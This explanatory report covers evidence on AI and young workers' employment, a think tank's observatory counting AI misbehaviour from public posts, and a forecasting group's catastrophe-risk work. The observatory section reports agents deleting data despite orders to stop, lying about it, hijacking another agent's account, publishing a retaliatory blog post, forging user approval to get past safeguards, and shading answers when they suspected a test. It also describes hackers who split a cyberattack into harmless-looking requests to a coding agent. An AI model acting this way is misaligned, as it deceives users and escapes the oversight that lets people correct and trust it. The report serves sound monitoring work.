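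ADP's clients are also larger than typical firms, so its records may not represent the whole job market. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the payroll data but by only 2 in the American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely on finance, information and professional services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Changes to the survey's weights may explain some of this. Even so, the 19% should not be applied to the whole country, since some of the missing workers may have found similar jobs at smaller or newer firms.

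### Studies that found no clear break

In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution began tracking AI's effect on the whole labour market. Their first report found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the shift had begun before AI was in wide use (Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, 2025). The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady (NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*). An update on October 14, 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment (EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

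The tracker measures changes in the occupational mix with a dissimilarity index. An analyst adds up the size of the change in each occupation's share of all jobs, whether a rise or a fall, and halves the total. The result is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

Such an index would barely show the payroll finding even if the finding were correct. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups made up less than 6% of the ADP sample, so a 19% shortfall among them is about 1% of all jobs and would move the index by about one point. The index would move less if the number of older workers in the same occupations grew. The tracker is good evidence that AI has not transformed the labour market, but weak evidence about the youngest workers.

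*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) poses a harder problem for the payroll study because it looks at young people directly. It found that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included those who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

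The two findings can both be true. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and works in a shop instead is employed, but not in an exposed occupation. An effect that built up gradually from 2023 would also be harder to see in a comparison of two recent summers. But if AI had made it very hard for graduates to find any work, Fairlie and Wu would probably have seen it.

### The missing 1.5 million jobs

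In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend implied. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". They think AI may be partly responsible, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

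The missing jobs are the difference between actual employment, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million there would have been if employment had stayed on its 2005 to 2019 path. Nobody can observe the second number. If growth after 2019 would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than before anyway, no jobs are missing.

The estimated shortfall depends heavily on such choices. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier paper by the same institute's chief economist, Levanon, found a shortfall twice as large. It projected forward the trend from 2015–2019, when white-collar industries grew by a steady 1.9% a year. The later estimate uses a longer period that includes the 2008 financial crisis, which lowers the expected growth. Levanon also seems to have counted more jobs as white-collar, since a shortfall of 3 million, or 8%, implies an expected total of over 37 million.

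The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. White-collar employment began falling in spring 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and before many firms could have reorganised around it. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the shortfall. Levanon observes that the shortfall was still growing in early 2026 and that the information industry, which includes much of the technology sector, accounted for less than a tenth of it.

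Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), researchers at the Richmond Fed, found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that workers less exposed to AI accounted for roughly half of the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. They call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor". That description seems to fit the Burning Glass figure too, because a slowdown that affects so many less exposed workers must have causes other than AI.

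### Looking for gains as well as losses

The same payroll records can also show where AI is helping workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using Anthropic's classification of requests to Claude, which separates tasks that users hand over from tasks they work on with the model. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, while employment of experienced workers was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly worked with the model. For each standard deviation increase in collaborative use, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew by about 2.4% more. Employment of the youngest workers grew quickly in occupations with more collaborative use according to Anthropic's March 2025 data, but the pattern is mixed in later releases.

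One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and less good at what people learn on the job. An experienced lawyer can use AI to draft a contract and then notice its mistakes. If this is right, an official who saw the pattern early could pay firms to train beginners, so that the beginners gain the experience AI makes more valuable.

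Demand for some skills has also grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of freelancers in which demand for writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that demand for "AI fluency" has grown elevenfold since 2022. That growth rate is a poor guide to the number of jobs, because almost nobody was asking for AI fluency in 2022.

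Levanon notes that white-collar industries kept producing more while their employment stalled, so output per worker rose. The stalled employment is bad for people looking for a first job, but the higher output per worker could eventually pay for higher wages or new services.

Payroll monitoring tends to find job losses sooner than gains. ADP assigns jobs to a 2010 list of occupations, so its data can show a fall in bookkeeping jobs but has no category for work that AI has created since. Someone looking for opportunities should also read job advertisements and the records of new businesses.

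### Telling AI apart from the business cycle

AI and an ordinary slowdown both reduce hiring, and both hurt beginners most. They should differ in other ways.

| What to watch | If AI is the cause | If the business cycle is the cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap once hiring recovers | Persists or widens | Narrows | Widened up to June 2026 |
| Output in exposed industries | Grows while jobs do not | Weakens along with jobs | Kept growing |
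| How people use AI in each occupation | Jobs fall where AI takes over tasks | Makes little difference | Jobs fell where AI takes over tasks |
| Young workers within one firm | Exposed jobs fall more | All jobs fall about equally | Exposed jobs fell more, but less clearly than first reported |
| States where people use AI most | Larger falls | No consistent pattern | Larger falls |

None of these tests is decisive alone. States that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, and a downturn can hit office work harder than other work. But a downturn alone would not explain why the losses depend on how people use AI. According to an earlier article in the Richmond Fed's series, the job-finding rate fell by 13 points between November 2022 and September 2025 for people with a strong attachment to work and by only 2 for others, a larger difference than in any previous recession. AI is probably responsible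 for some of the gap among young workers, though nobody can yet say how much.

The first test in the table should soon become more informative. In September's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) saw growing evidence that the labour market was regaining momentum, and employers added 165,000 jobs in October. Stanford and ADP now publish their figures on a public dashboard (Fortune, 2026), so anyone can check whether exposed young workers share in the recovery. If the gap closes over a year of strong hiring, the economists who blamed interest rates will have been largely right.

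A better test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this because ADP removes firms' identities from the data. Even if they knew the identities, they would have to account for firms choosing whether to adopt AI, since those that do may already have been growing or shrinking.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, has proposed using revenue from AI-driven growth to create jobs in care, education and public services. That is a large commitment to make on an uncertain signal, and collecting better data would be a much cheaper first step. American employers already report each worker's wages to state governments every quarter. If they all also reported occupations, researchers could follow young workers in jobs exposed to AI at nearly every firm in the country.

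## Counting AI misbehaviour from public posts: the Loss of Control Observatory

Nobody outside the AI companies has records of what AI agents do that compare to the payroll records economists use to count both jobs kept and jobs lost. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, has tried to fill part of this gap with its Loss of Control Observatory, funded by AISI. The Observatory searches the social network X for posts in which people show an AI system deceiving them or defying their instructions, and counts the separate incidents.

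*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first five months of results. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but counts an incident as "scheming-related" if the system either acted against people's wishes or hid what it was doing. Most of the incidents therefore fall short of scheming. Very few come close to a real loss of control, despite the observatory's name.

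### What news-based collections miss

CLTR wanted evidence of AI misbehaviour from real use. Laboratory tests had already produced many examples of AI systems deceiving people, but some experiments strongly encourage a model to misbehave. A test can also show that a model is able to deceive without showing how often it does so in ordinary work.

The existing collections of real incidents depend heavily on journalists. The best known, the AI Incident Database, numbers each incident and links it to published reports. It covers every kind of harm involving AI, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026. Incident 1697, shown on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page, involved a former police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Newspapers covered that case because it had a victim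 and a guilty plea, but they rarely cover a coding agent that deletes a programmer's files and lies about it.

The OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger, with about 18,712 entries by autumn 2026, but each entry covers what journalists treat as one story. When news media reported the observatory's figures for July, the monitor recorded the story, which covered more than 300 incidents, as a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

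The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. Dividing by the total is good practice, but this total depends on how much journalists write about AI, so news about a wave of product launches would lower the share even if no product had become safer.

News-based collections can also be slow. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say a report may take days, weeks or months to enter a database, and even the EU's legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from 2 to 15 days, whereas an emergency team may need to know within hours or minutes. Software that reads posts as they appear could be that fast, but the observatory didn't publish its July totals until August 28.

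CLTR chose X because many programmers and AI researchers post there and some earlier incidents had surfaced there first. These users are like the sentinel clinics in flu surveillance, except that they report only when they choose to.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The first results cover October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026.

| Stage | Posts or incidents left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
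| Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts passed by a cheap AI model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scored at least 5 out of 9 by a stronger model | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

The team searches for posts that mention AI and contain either a word suggesting misbehaviour, such as "sabotage" or "without permission", or an expression of shock, such as "yikes" or a skull emoji. A post must also contain an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, because the team wants to see what the AI system did, not just read a description.

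A cheap language model then discards plainly irrelevant posts. It is instructed to keep any doubtful ones, since a later stage can remove false alarms but cannot recover discarded posts.

The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post and its images and gives a score from 0 to 9. A post without a transcript should get 0. A score of 4 means the behaviour is unusual but an innocent explanation remains plausible. A score of 5 means the evidence is clear and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an innocent one, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. The model should choose the lower score when in doubt and treat a possible mistake as a mistake. The instructions also exclude jokes, advertising, complaints about political bias and cases where the user provoked the behaviour.

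Removing duplicates is harder than it sounds, because one story can produce many posts. In one case, an agent went on deleting or archiving hundreds of a user's emails while she told it to stop, and 112 of the 895 posts were about it. The team removed duplicates in three steps:

1. Software compared the wording of the summaries, giving more weight to rare words, and grouped those that were similar enough. This left 809 groups.
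2. It merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts fell within 60 days and shared some wording. This left 690.
3. The team reviewed every group of three or more posts and corrected the mistakes, which brought the total to 698. The paper calls this manual review, but its list of software names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool.

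The second step can group unrelated events, because if A matches B and B matches C, it puts all three together. It had merged six separate cases of Claude deleting people's data into one incident this way, and the review rightly separated them.

The review also counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five separate incidents, apparently by mistake. According to the paper, two of the posts report the same deleted database, two report the same wiped codebase, and the fifth summarises several cases. The database deletion also appears to be the well-known one of July 2025, three months before the collection period began. A few errors make little difference to a total of 698, but this one shows that the observatory dates an incident by when somebody posts about it. If people repost old stories whenever the subject becomes popular, the count can rise without any new misbehaviour.

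### How serious the incidents were

| Score | What it means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or somewhat doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of limited misbehaviour | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step or concealed misbehaviour | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic misbehaviour | 0 |

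The score combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a small lie in a complete transcript can score higher than a dangerous act in a cropped screenshot. About 74% of the incidents barely met the threshold, and a threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

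Other cases were more strange than harmful. One agent, asked to start a second AI model, failed to do so and pretended to be that model for seven hours. Another lost access to a chat service and took over a different agent's account to keep posting. Google's Gemini sometimes mistook a real request for a test and adjusted its answer to impress the tester. Evaluators worry about models recognising tests, but few people had looked for this opposite problem.

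Some incidents did real damage. Claude Code deleted a company's production systems, including two and a half years of students' work. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund gave about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a working environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues admit that poor understanding could explain the most damaging cases at least as well as scheming. The agents may have misread an instruction or failed to foresee what a command would do. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting future harm, even if it makes little difference to someone who has lost their files. More capable models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a model that pursues its own goals may become more dangerous as it improves.

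Several of the examples also rely on the AI system's own confession. In one, an agent "admitted" that it preferred a design because it would keep the agent in control. Language models readily produce a plausible account of their motives when a user accuses them of something, so these confessions are weaker evidence than a log of what the agent did.

### What a check on 52 posts can show

To find out whether a model could do the scoring, two experts each scored 52 posts, and the team then gave the same posts to nine models. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

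kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between scores ÷ average squared gap expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts had a kappa of 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of the nine, and was also the most consistent when rescoring the same post.

If the average squared gap expected by chance were 10, a value of 0.70 would mean that the experts' average squared gap was 3, which is a typical gap of about 1.7 points. That is large, because a single point decides whether a post counts and most of the incidents scored exactly 5.

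The model's 0.77 suggests that it scores posts about as well as an expert does, not better. Averaging two people's scores cancels some of their errors, so a consensus is easier to agree with than either person alone. A third expert as reliable as the first two should score about 0.76 against that consensus. With only 52 posts, the margin of error is also roughly 0.1 either way. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar trial, which compared eight models with two expert reviewers, so this kind of check is becoming normal practice.

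But the experts and the model could agree and still be wrong, because they saw the same screenshots. A good forgery would fool all of them and count as agreement.

The team also chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, whereas almost every post in the real collection is irrelevant. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2% of the irrelevant posts that reach it, that would produce about 366 false incidents, or 41% of the 895. A test on 52 irrelevant posts would miss this error about 90% of the time. A more useful check would be for people to investigate a random 100 of the 895 incidents, contacting the users where possible, and report how many were real.

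The largest gap is that the check does not measure how many incidents the observatory missed. The cheap model rejected about 3.2 million posts. If someone read 10,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the rest could still include more than 900 relevant posts, more than the pipeline found. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 a random 200,000 rejected posts would roughly double its workload but could reduce that upper limit to about 50, not counting any that Opus itself failed to recognise.

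Comparison with other lists would also help. The observatory's team found that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of their incidents, but they would learn more about their own misses by checking how many incidents on other lists they had found. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. If the observatory had found only half of those from the same months, it would probably be missing at least half of the cases that people report publicly.

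Comparing public lists cannot reveal incidents that nobody noticed. A person has to catch an AI system lying before they can post about it, so the observatory mostly finds failed deception. If models became better at concealing their actions, the count would fall.

### Testing the claim that misbehaviour is rising

The observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the whole period, the daily count grew by about 47% a month. The rise is far too large to be due to chance, but it could have several causes.

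People may simply have been complaining more about AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues test this with two comparisons from the same months. Posts that passed the cheap model's screen rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, both much less than the 4.9-fold rise in the count. When they adjusted for both, the count still grew by about 27% a month. This answers the objection well, because if users had only been complaining more, clear cases should have grown at about the same rate as vague ones.

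The comparisons do not account for growth in the use of agents. Most complaints about AI concern chatbots, which can mislead people but cannot delete their files. Agents can delete files, and they leave logs that users can easily screenshot. If people moved from chatbots to agents that winter, well-documented incidents would increase sharply while general complaints rose only slightly, which is the pattern the observatory found.

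Many people probably did. OpenClaw, a free tool that lets an AI model operate a person's accounts and computer, came out in November 2025, one month into the collection period. It was involved in the email and matplotlib cases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also released more capable models for agents during those months. Counting the incidents again without those involving OpenClaw would show how much of the rise came from that one product. This should be possible because the scoring model already records which AI systems each post mentions.

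The missing figure is the denominator, the total number of sessions in which an agent could have misbehaved. The count is the product of four quantities:

incidents counted = agent sessions × share with misbehaviour × share posted × share detected.

Only the product is known. The table shows what a 4.9-fold rise would imply about the models if the observatory's ability to detect an incident stayed the same.

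| Growth in agent sessions | Growth in the share posted | Change in misbehaviour per session |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as high |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times as high |
| 5 times | None | About the same |
| 5 times | 1.7 times | About 40% lower |

All four rows fit the observatory's data, so the count cannot show whether models became more or less likely to misbehave. The paper acknowledges this and lists wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting as possible causes. The CDC has a denominator for flu because clinics also record patients who don't have it. The observatory has no equivalent, because people rarely post screenshots of agents that did what they were told.

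Publicity can change the share of incidents that people post about. Counting the email case once keeps its 112 posts from inflating the total, but the total still includes posts by people whom the case prompted to share their own stories. Alarming news may have distorted flu searches in a similar way.

Faked screenshots are a more limited problem. The scoring instructions filter out memes and promotional posts, where fakes are most common, and include a check that the evidence is plausible. A link to a shared conversation is much harder to fake, though most agents don't produce one. The paper compares the observatory to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but a sudden cluster is still worth investigating. Fakes can't easily explain the trend, because a constant share of them would inflate the counts for the first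 and last months by the same proportion.

The evidence supports two conclusions, but not the claim that the models themselves were getting worse. First, AI systems in ordinary use sometimes ignore direct orders, get around restrictions and lie about it, as they had done in laboratories. A few dozen well-documented cases are enough to establish this, however many sessions there were in total. Second, the total number of such incidents very probably rose that winter, because otherwise users would have had to become about five times as likely to post about the same kind of event. That total matters to anyone preparing for harm, even if each session was as safe as before.

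### The record of July 2026

News reports in late August made the trend sound simpler. The News International, for instance, reported a record high. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact figures, which look different when compared with the winter's.

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 – November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 – March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
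| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's increase looks dramatic because June had so few incidents. The daily rate had halved since the winter, and in July it only returned to its earlier level. If the winter's growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had about 60 incidents a day. The highest rate was in the 30 days that ended on August 7, but it was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

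The doubling from June to July is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect a change in the models. Incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents were in the news that summer, which may have encouraged people to post. The spring decline could mean that agents behaved better or that users stopped posting about behaviour that no longer surprised them. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the observatory's warning that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems.

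The observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by August 9, and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a similar total for 2026 alone. Most had caused no serious harm. According to InternetUA, the share with more serious consequences had grown. That would be more worrying than the total, because more posting alone would not obviously raise the share. But serious cases are few, so a handful can change the share.

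In some of the new examples, agents forged permission. One inserted a fake message from its user into the conversation to simulate consent. Another invented an order to delete a folder of source code and imitated the user's writing style. A third forged the human approval that the rules required for an action. An agent can easily imitate an approval that arrives as text in the conversation, so where human approval is a safeguard, the software that carries out the action should verify it through a channel the agent can't write to.

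### What only the companies can see

Companies that run AI models log ordinary sessions as well as bad ones, so they could calculate a rate of misbehaviour. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that they search these logs for scheming, read the worst cases and work out what fraction of all sessions those cases make up. If the worst cases were harmless, the company could stop there and look again a few months later. Zhang's study of real coding sessions shows that such a rate can be measured.

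The logs probably also contain far more incidents than X does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. That figure is not directly comparable with the observatory's count, since companies also monitor their own tests and may flag much milder behaviour. The observatory has asked AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

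*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from the British non-profit Arcadia Impact, considers how much outsiders could detect without AI companies' help. It draws on a review of the research and interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and nuclear weapons monitoring. It concludes that open-source intelligence on loss of control is worth building now, but that it is "complementary, not primary". Public sources can reveal anomalies and strengthen the case for access to private data. They cannot by themselves detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the most useful evidence is in the private records of companies that build or host AI systems.

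The paper ranks public transcripts among its three most promising sources and cites the observatory as proof that the method works. This endorsement is not independent, because the paper's expert adviser was Shaffer Shane, the observatory paper's lead author. The paper's main conclusion is more persuasive, because an adviser who runs a public-source monitor would have had little reason to push for it.

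Bollinger and colleagues are less convincing when they say that outsiders could use all three sources without help from AI companies or security agencies. One source is evidence of AI systems making unexpected connections or copying themselves to other computers, and in their own table they rate the feasibility of detecting this as low without regulatory access. Outsiders will also see less as people run more AI models on their own machines instead of through large cloud providers.

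They also warn that people may lose control gradually, by checking an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's indicators could miss this passive kind of loss, and posts on X would not reveal it either, because the people involved would see nothing worth posting about.

Outsiders could still get their own denominator by copying flu surveillance more closely. Suppose a research group paid 1,000 programmers to log every agent session and report each week how many had gone wrong, even if none had. At 50 sessions each, that would be 50,000 sessions a week. If 1 in 1,000 involved serious misbehaviour, the group would expect about 50 cases a week and would probably notice within a week or two if the rate doubled. Programmers who sign up may not be typical, and they would miss anything an agent hid successfully. But because the same people would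 report in the same way every week, a viral story would affect the results much less than it affects the number of posts on X.

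## A weekly watch for global catastrophes: the Sentinel team

Sentinel, a small non-profit registered in the United States, searches the world's news for anything that could lead to a global catastrophe, from a new virus to a war between nuclear powers. Its scope is much wider than that of the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches one website for one kind of event. Each week, Sentinel's forecasters publish a summary of the most worrying events, with probabilities for what might follow. Despite the team's name, its work is closer to horizon scanning than to sentinel monitoring, because it does not limit itself to a few fixed points.

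### Five forecasters and two million news items

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, and Rai Sur, a software engineer, founded Sentinel. Sempere had earlier co-founded Samotsvety, a group that won a CSET forecasting competition by a wide margin. According to Sempere and Sur's *Sentinel funding memo* (2024), Sentinel received its first grant, of $10,000, in March 2024 and another $85,000 by July.

The founders argue that many projects on catastrophic risk depend on a theory of how the catastrophe will happen, and that it may take years to discover that the theory is wrong. People who follow events week by week can correct themselves sooner. They may also be most useful during a crisis, when the details are known and powerful people are making decisions.

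By November 2025 Sentinel was spending about $300,000 a year, as Sur and Sempere (2025) report in *Sentinel*, a fundraising post. About $85,000 of that went to five part-time forecasters, most of them with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The newsletter had 3,936 subscribers, 39 of whom paid although all of it was free.

The weekly routine has four steps:

1. Software collects millions of news items, along with posts from X and Reddit.
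2. Language models make a first selection, Sentinel explains on its newsletter's page.
3. The forecasters discuss what remains and estimate probabilities.
4. The newsletter prints the team's combined probability for each question, usually with the lowest and highest individual answers, and a colour for the overall level of alert. Green means that the team sees no sign of a global catastrophe in the near future.

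The second step is unavoidable because the software was already analysing about 2 million items a week in 2024. At one second each, a person would need 556 hours to look at them all, or about 14 full-time weeks. The language models therefore determine almost everything the forecasters see, and nobody is likely to notice if they discard something important.

Cost limits how much Sentinel can monitor with models. Sur and Sempere wanted to cover about 100,000 Reddit communities, but even a shallow reading would cost roughly 50 cents per community, or $50,000 for one pass. Sentinel was spending about $500 a month on such services. Like the observatory, the team found that a cheap model could do the first pass and a stronger one could examine what remained.

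### The emergency team that stayed in reserve

Sentinel's founders also wanted to respond to the dangers they found. Their model was VaccinateCA, a group of volunteers, mostly from technology companies, who called American pharmacies during the COVID-19 pandemic and published which ones had vaccine. Sentinel would keep a reserve of people with varied skills, ready to build a website, gather data or alert officials when the forecasters warned of a danger.

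Some early critics told the founders to focus on forecasting and leave the response to others. The founders replied that a response team working alongside the forecasters could start sooner, and that professional emergency services might be too sceptical of an unfamiliar threat. They admitted the idea was unproven.

About ten people had joined Sentinel's reserve by mid-2024, but Sentinel gave it less attention in 2025 because money was short. The founders' account of that year's progress mentions no deployment. The founders proposed a $130,000 alert system, a head of emergency response at $150,000 a year, a $100,000 emergency fund and three drills for $45,000, none of which had funding in November 2025. A page on Sentinel's website, still online in July 2026, describes the response team as "somewhat inactive".

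This weakens the founders' estimate of what Sentinel could achieve. They calculate that a fully funded Sentinel would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster by 0.035 percentage points (range 0.004 to 0.11), and they say that much of their impact depends on how people use their forecasts in a crisis. Sentinel now produces forecasts but has little capacity to respond, so readers would have to decide for themselves how to act on a warning.

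### From one espionage campaign to a 14% forecast

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack other organisations. It announced this on November 13, and Sentinel covered it in its November 17 roundup. Anthropic attributed the campaign, which had roughly 30 targets, to a group backed by the Chinese state.

The hackers divided the attack into small requests that each looked legitimate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*. People still checked the AI agents' work and redirected them. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes the attack as apparently the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets, but notes that the damage was unknown. The attack was therefore good evidence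 that the method could work, but not of how much harm it would do.

Later evidence made the campaign look more important. When Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts it had banned, it gave this campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although the hackers had used no more techniques than a typical medium-risk group. They stood out because an AI agent had coordinated the steps, which an analyst who only counted techniques would have missed.

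The danger grew in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found critical flaws in every major operating system, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*. In *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* on April 20, Sempere (2026) noted that British and German banks were examining the risks and published the team's forecasts for the next 12 months. The forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage, with individual answers from 5% to 25%. They gave a 1.6% chance that one would occur and the American stock market would then fall at least 27% within ten trading days.

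The forecasters identified three attacks from the early 2000s that had passed $15 billion: the email worms Klez, Sobig and Mydoom. Three in about 26 years suggests an 11% chance in any one year, and 14% is only slightly higher. But all three came within a few years of each other, when email was new to many people. Someone who thought that period was exceptional would start from a much lower base rate and see 14% as a large increase due to AI.

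At a probability of 14%, the expected loss from such attacks is at least $2.1 billion. At 5%, the most sceptical forecaster's estimate, it is at least $750 million. Either figure would justify substantial spending on prevention, though no single purchase will prevent every large cyberattack.

The deadline is April 20, 2027, so the forecast is still open. By July 2026, according to the website State of AI, no AI-driven attack had been serious enough to cause an emergency debate at NATO or the UN, but misuse had become more common. Malpedia's index entry *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) links the original campaign to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse and labels that report with more than 30 groups. Britain's cyber agency then reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. The team had identified a real danger, but the forecast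 is about a $15 billion attack, so a rise in ordinary attacks does not count towards it.

### How to score a probability

A forecast of 14% is not wrong if the event happens, or right if it doesn't. Forecasters are therefore judged over many questions, usually with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

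One of Sentinel's clearest tests was whether the United States would strike Iran before April 2026. Sentinel published five forecasts on this question in its weekly summaries, and the strike came within a week of the last forecast.

| Forecast published | Probability of a strike before April | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| January 19 | 34% | 0.44 |
| January 26 | 66% | 0.12 |
| February 2 | 52% | 0.23 |
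| February 16 | 69% | 0.10 |
| February 23 | 66% | 0.12 |

The average is 0.20, somewhat better than always saying 50%. But the February 16 summary gave a lower probability for a strike before July (48%) than for one before April, which can't be right because any strike before April is also before July. The two figures were probably swapped, in which case the average is 0.23.

Readers had about a month's warning that a strike on Iran was more likely than not. The timing surprised the forecasters, who on February 23 gave only a 38% chance of a strike by March 8. The alert colour gave no warning. It was green in every issue from January 26 to February 23 and turned yellow only after the strike. The team could fairly reply that the colour is meant to warn of global catastrophes, and that a strike on Iran need not become one.

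A forecast's score can look harsh when the event happens soon after the deadline. In early November 2025, Sentinel gave a 52% chance of an American airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December. No strike came by then, so the forecast scored 0.27. American forces attacked Caracas on January 3, about a month after the deadline.

Across all its resolved questions, Sentinel reported a Brier score of 0.1777 in November 2025. Sur and Sempere say it is unclear what to compare this with, because they do not choose questions for their difficulty. They are right to be cautious, since the same score can be good or bad:

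skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ score of a simple rule).

If half the events on Sentinel's list happened, always saying 50% would score 0.25, and Sentinel's score would be 29% better. If only 15% happened, always saying 15% would score 0.1275, and Sentinel's score would be 39% worse. Publishing the share of events that happened would let readers make this comparison, but it would be fairer to compare Sentinel with other forecasters who answered the same questions on the same day.

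### Why catastrophes leave no track record

None of these scores shows whether Sentinel can forecast a global catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a particular catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. That tenfold difference could justify very different budgets. The chance of a century without the catastrophe is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. A hundred quiet years would therefore shift the odds towards the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5.

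The Brier score also barely rewards forecasters for estimating small probabilities accurately. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, a forecaster who always says 1% will score 0.0099 on average, and one who always says 0% will score 0.01. The second forecaster will have the better score in every year without a catastrophe. Another method, the logarithmic score, penalizes a forecaster without limit for saying 0%, but only if the event occurs.

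Sentinel can instead build a track record by forecasting events that might precede a catastrophe. According to its fundraising page on Manifund, the team correctly anticipated the World Health Organization's declaration of mpox as an international emergency. One success that the team chose to report is weak evidence, but results on hundreds of such questions would be informative. Readers would still have to assume that people who forecast emergency declarations well can also judge whether an outbreak could kill millions. That is plausible, though forecasters have far more past declarations to learn from than global catastrophes.

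### How much of this AI could do

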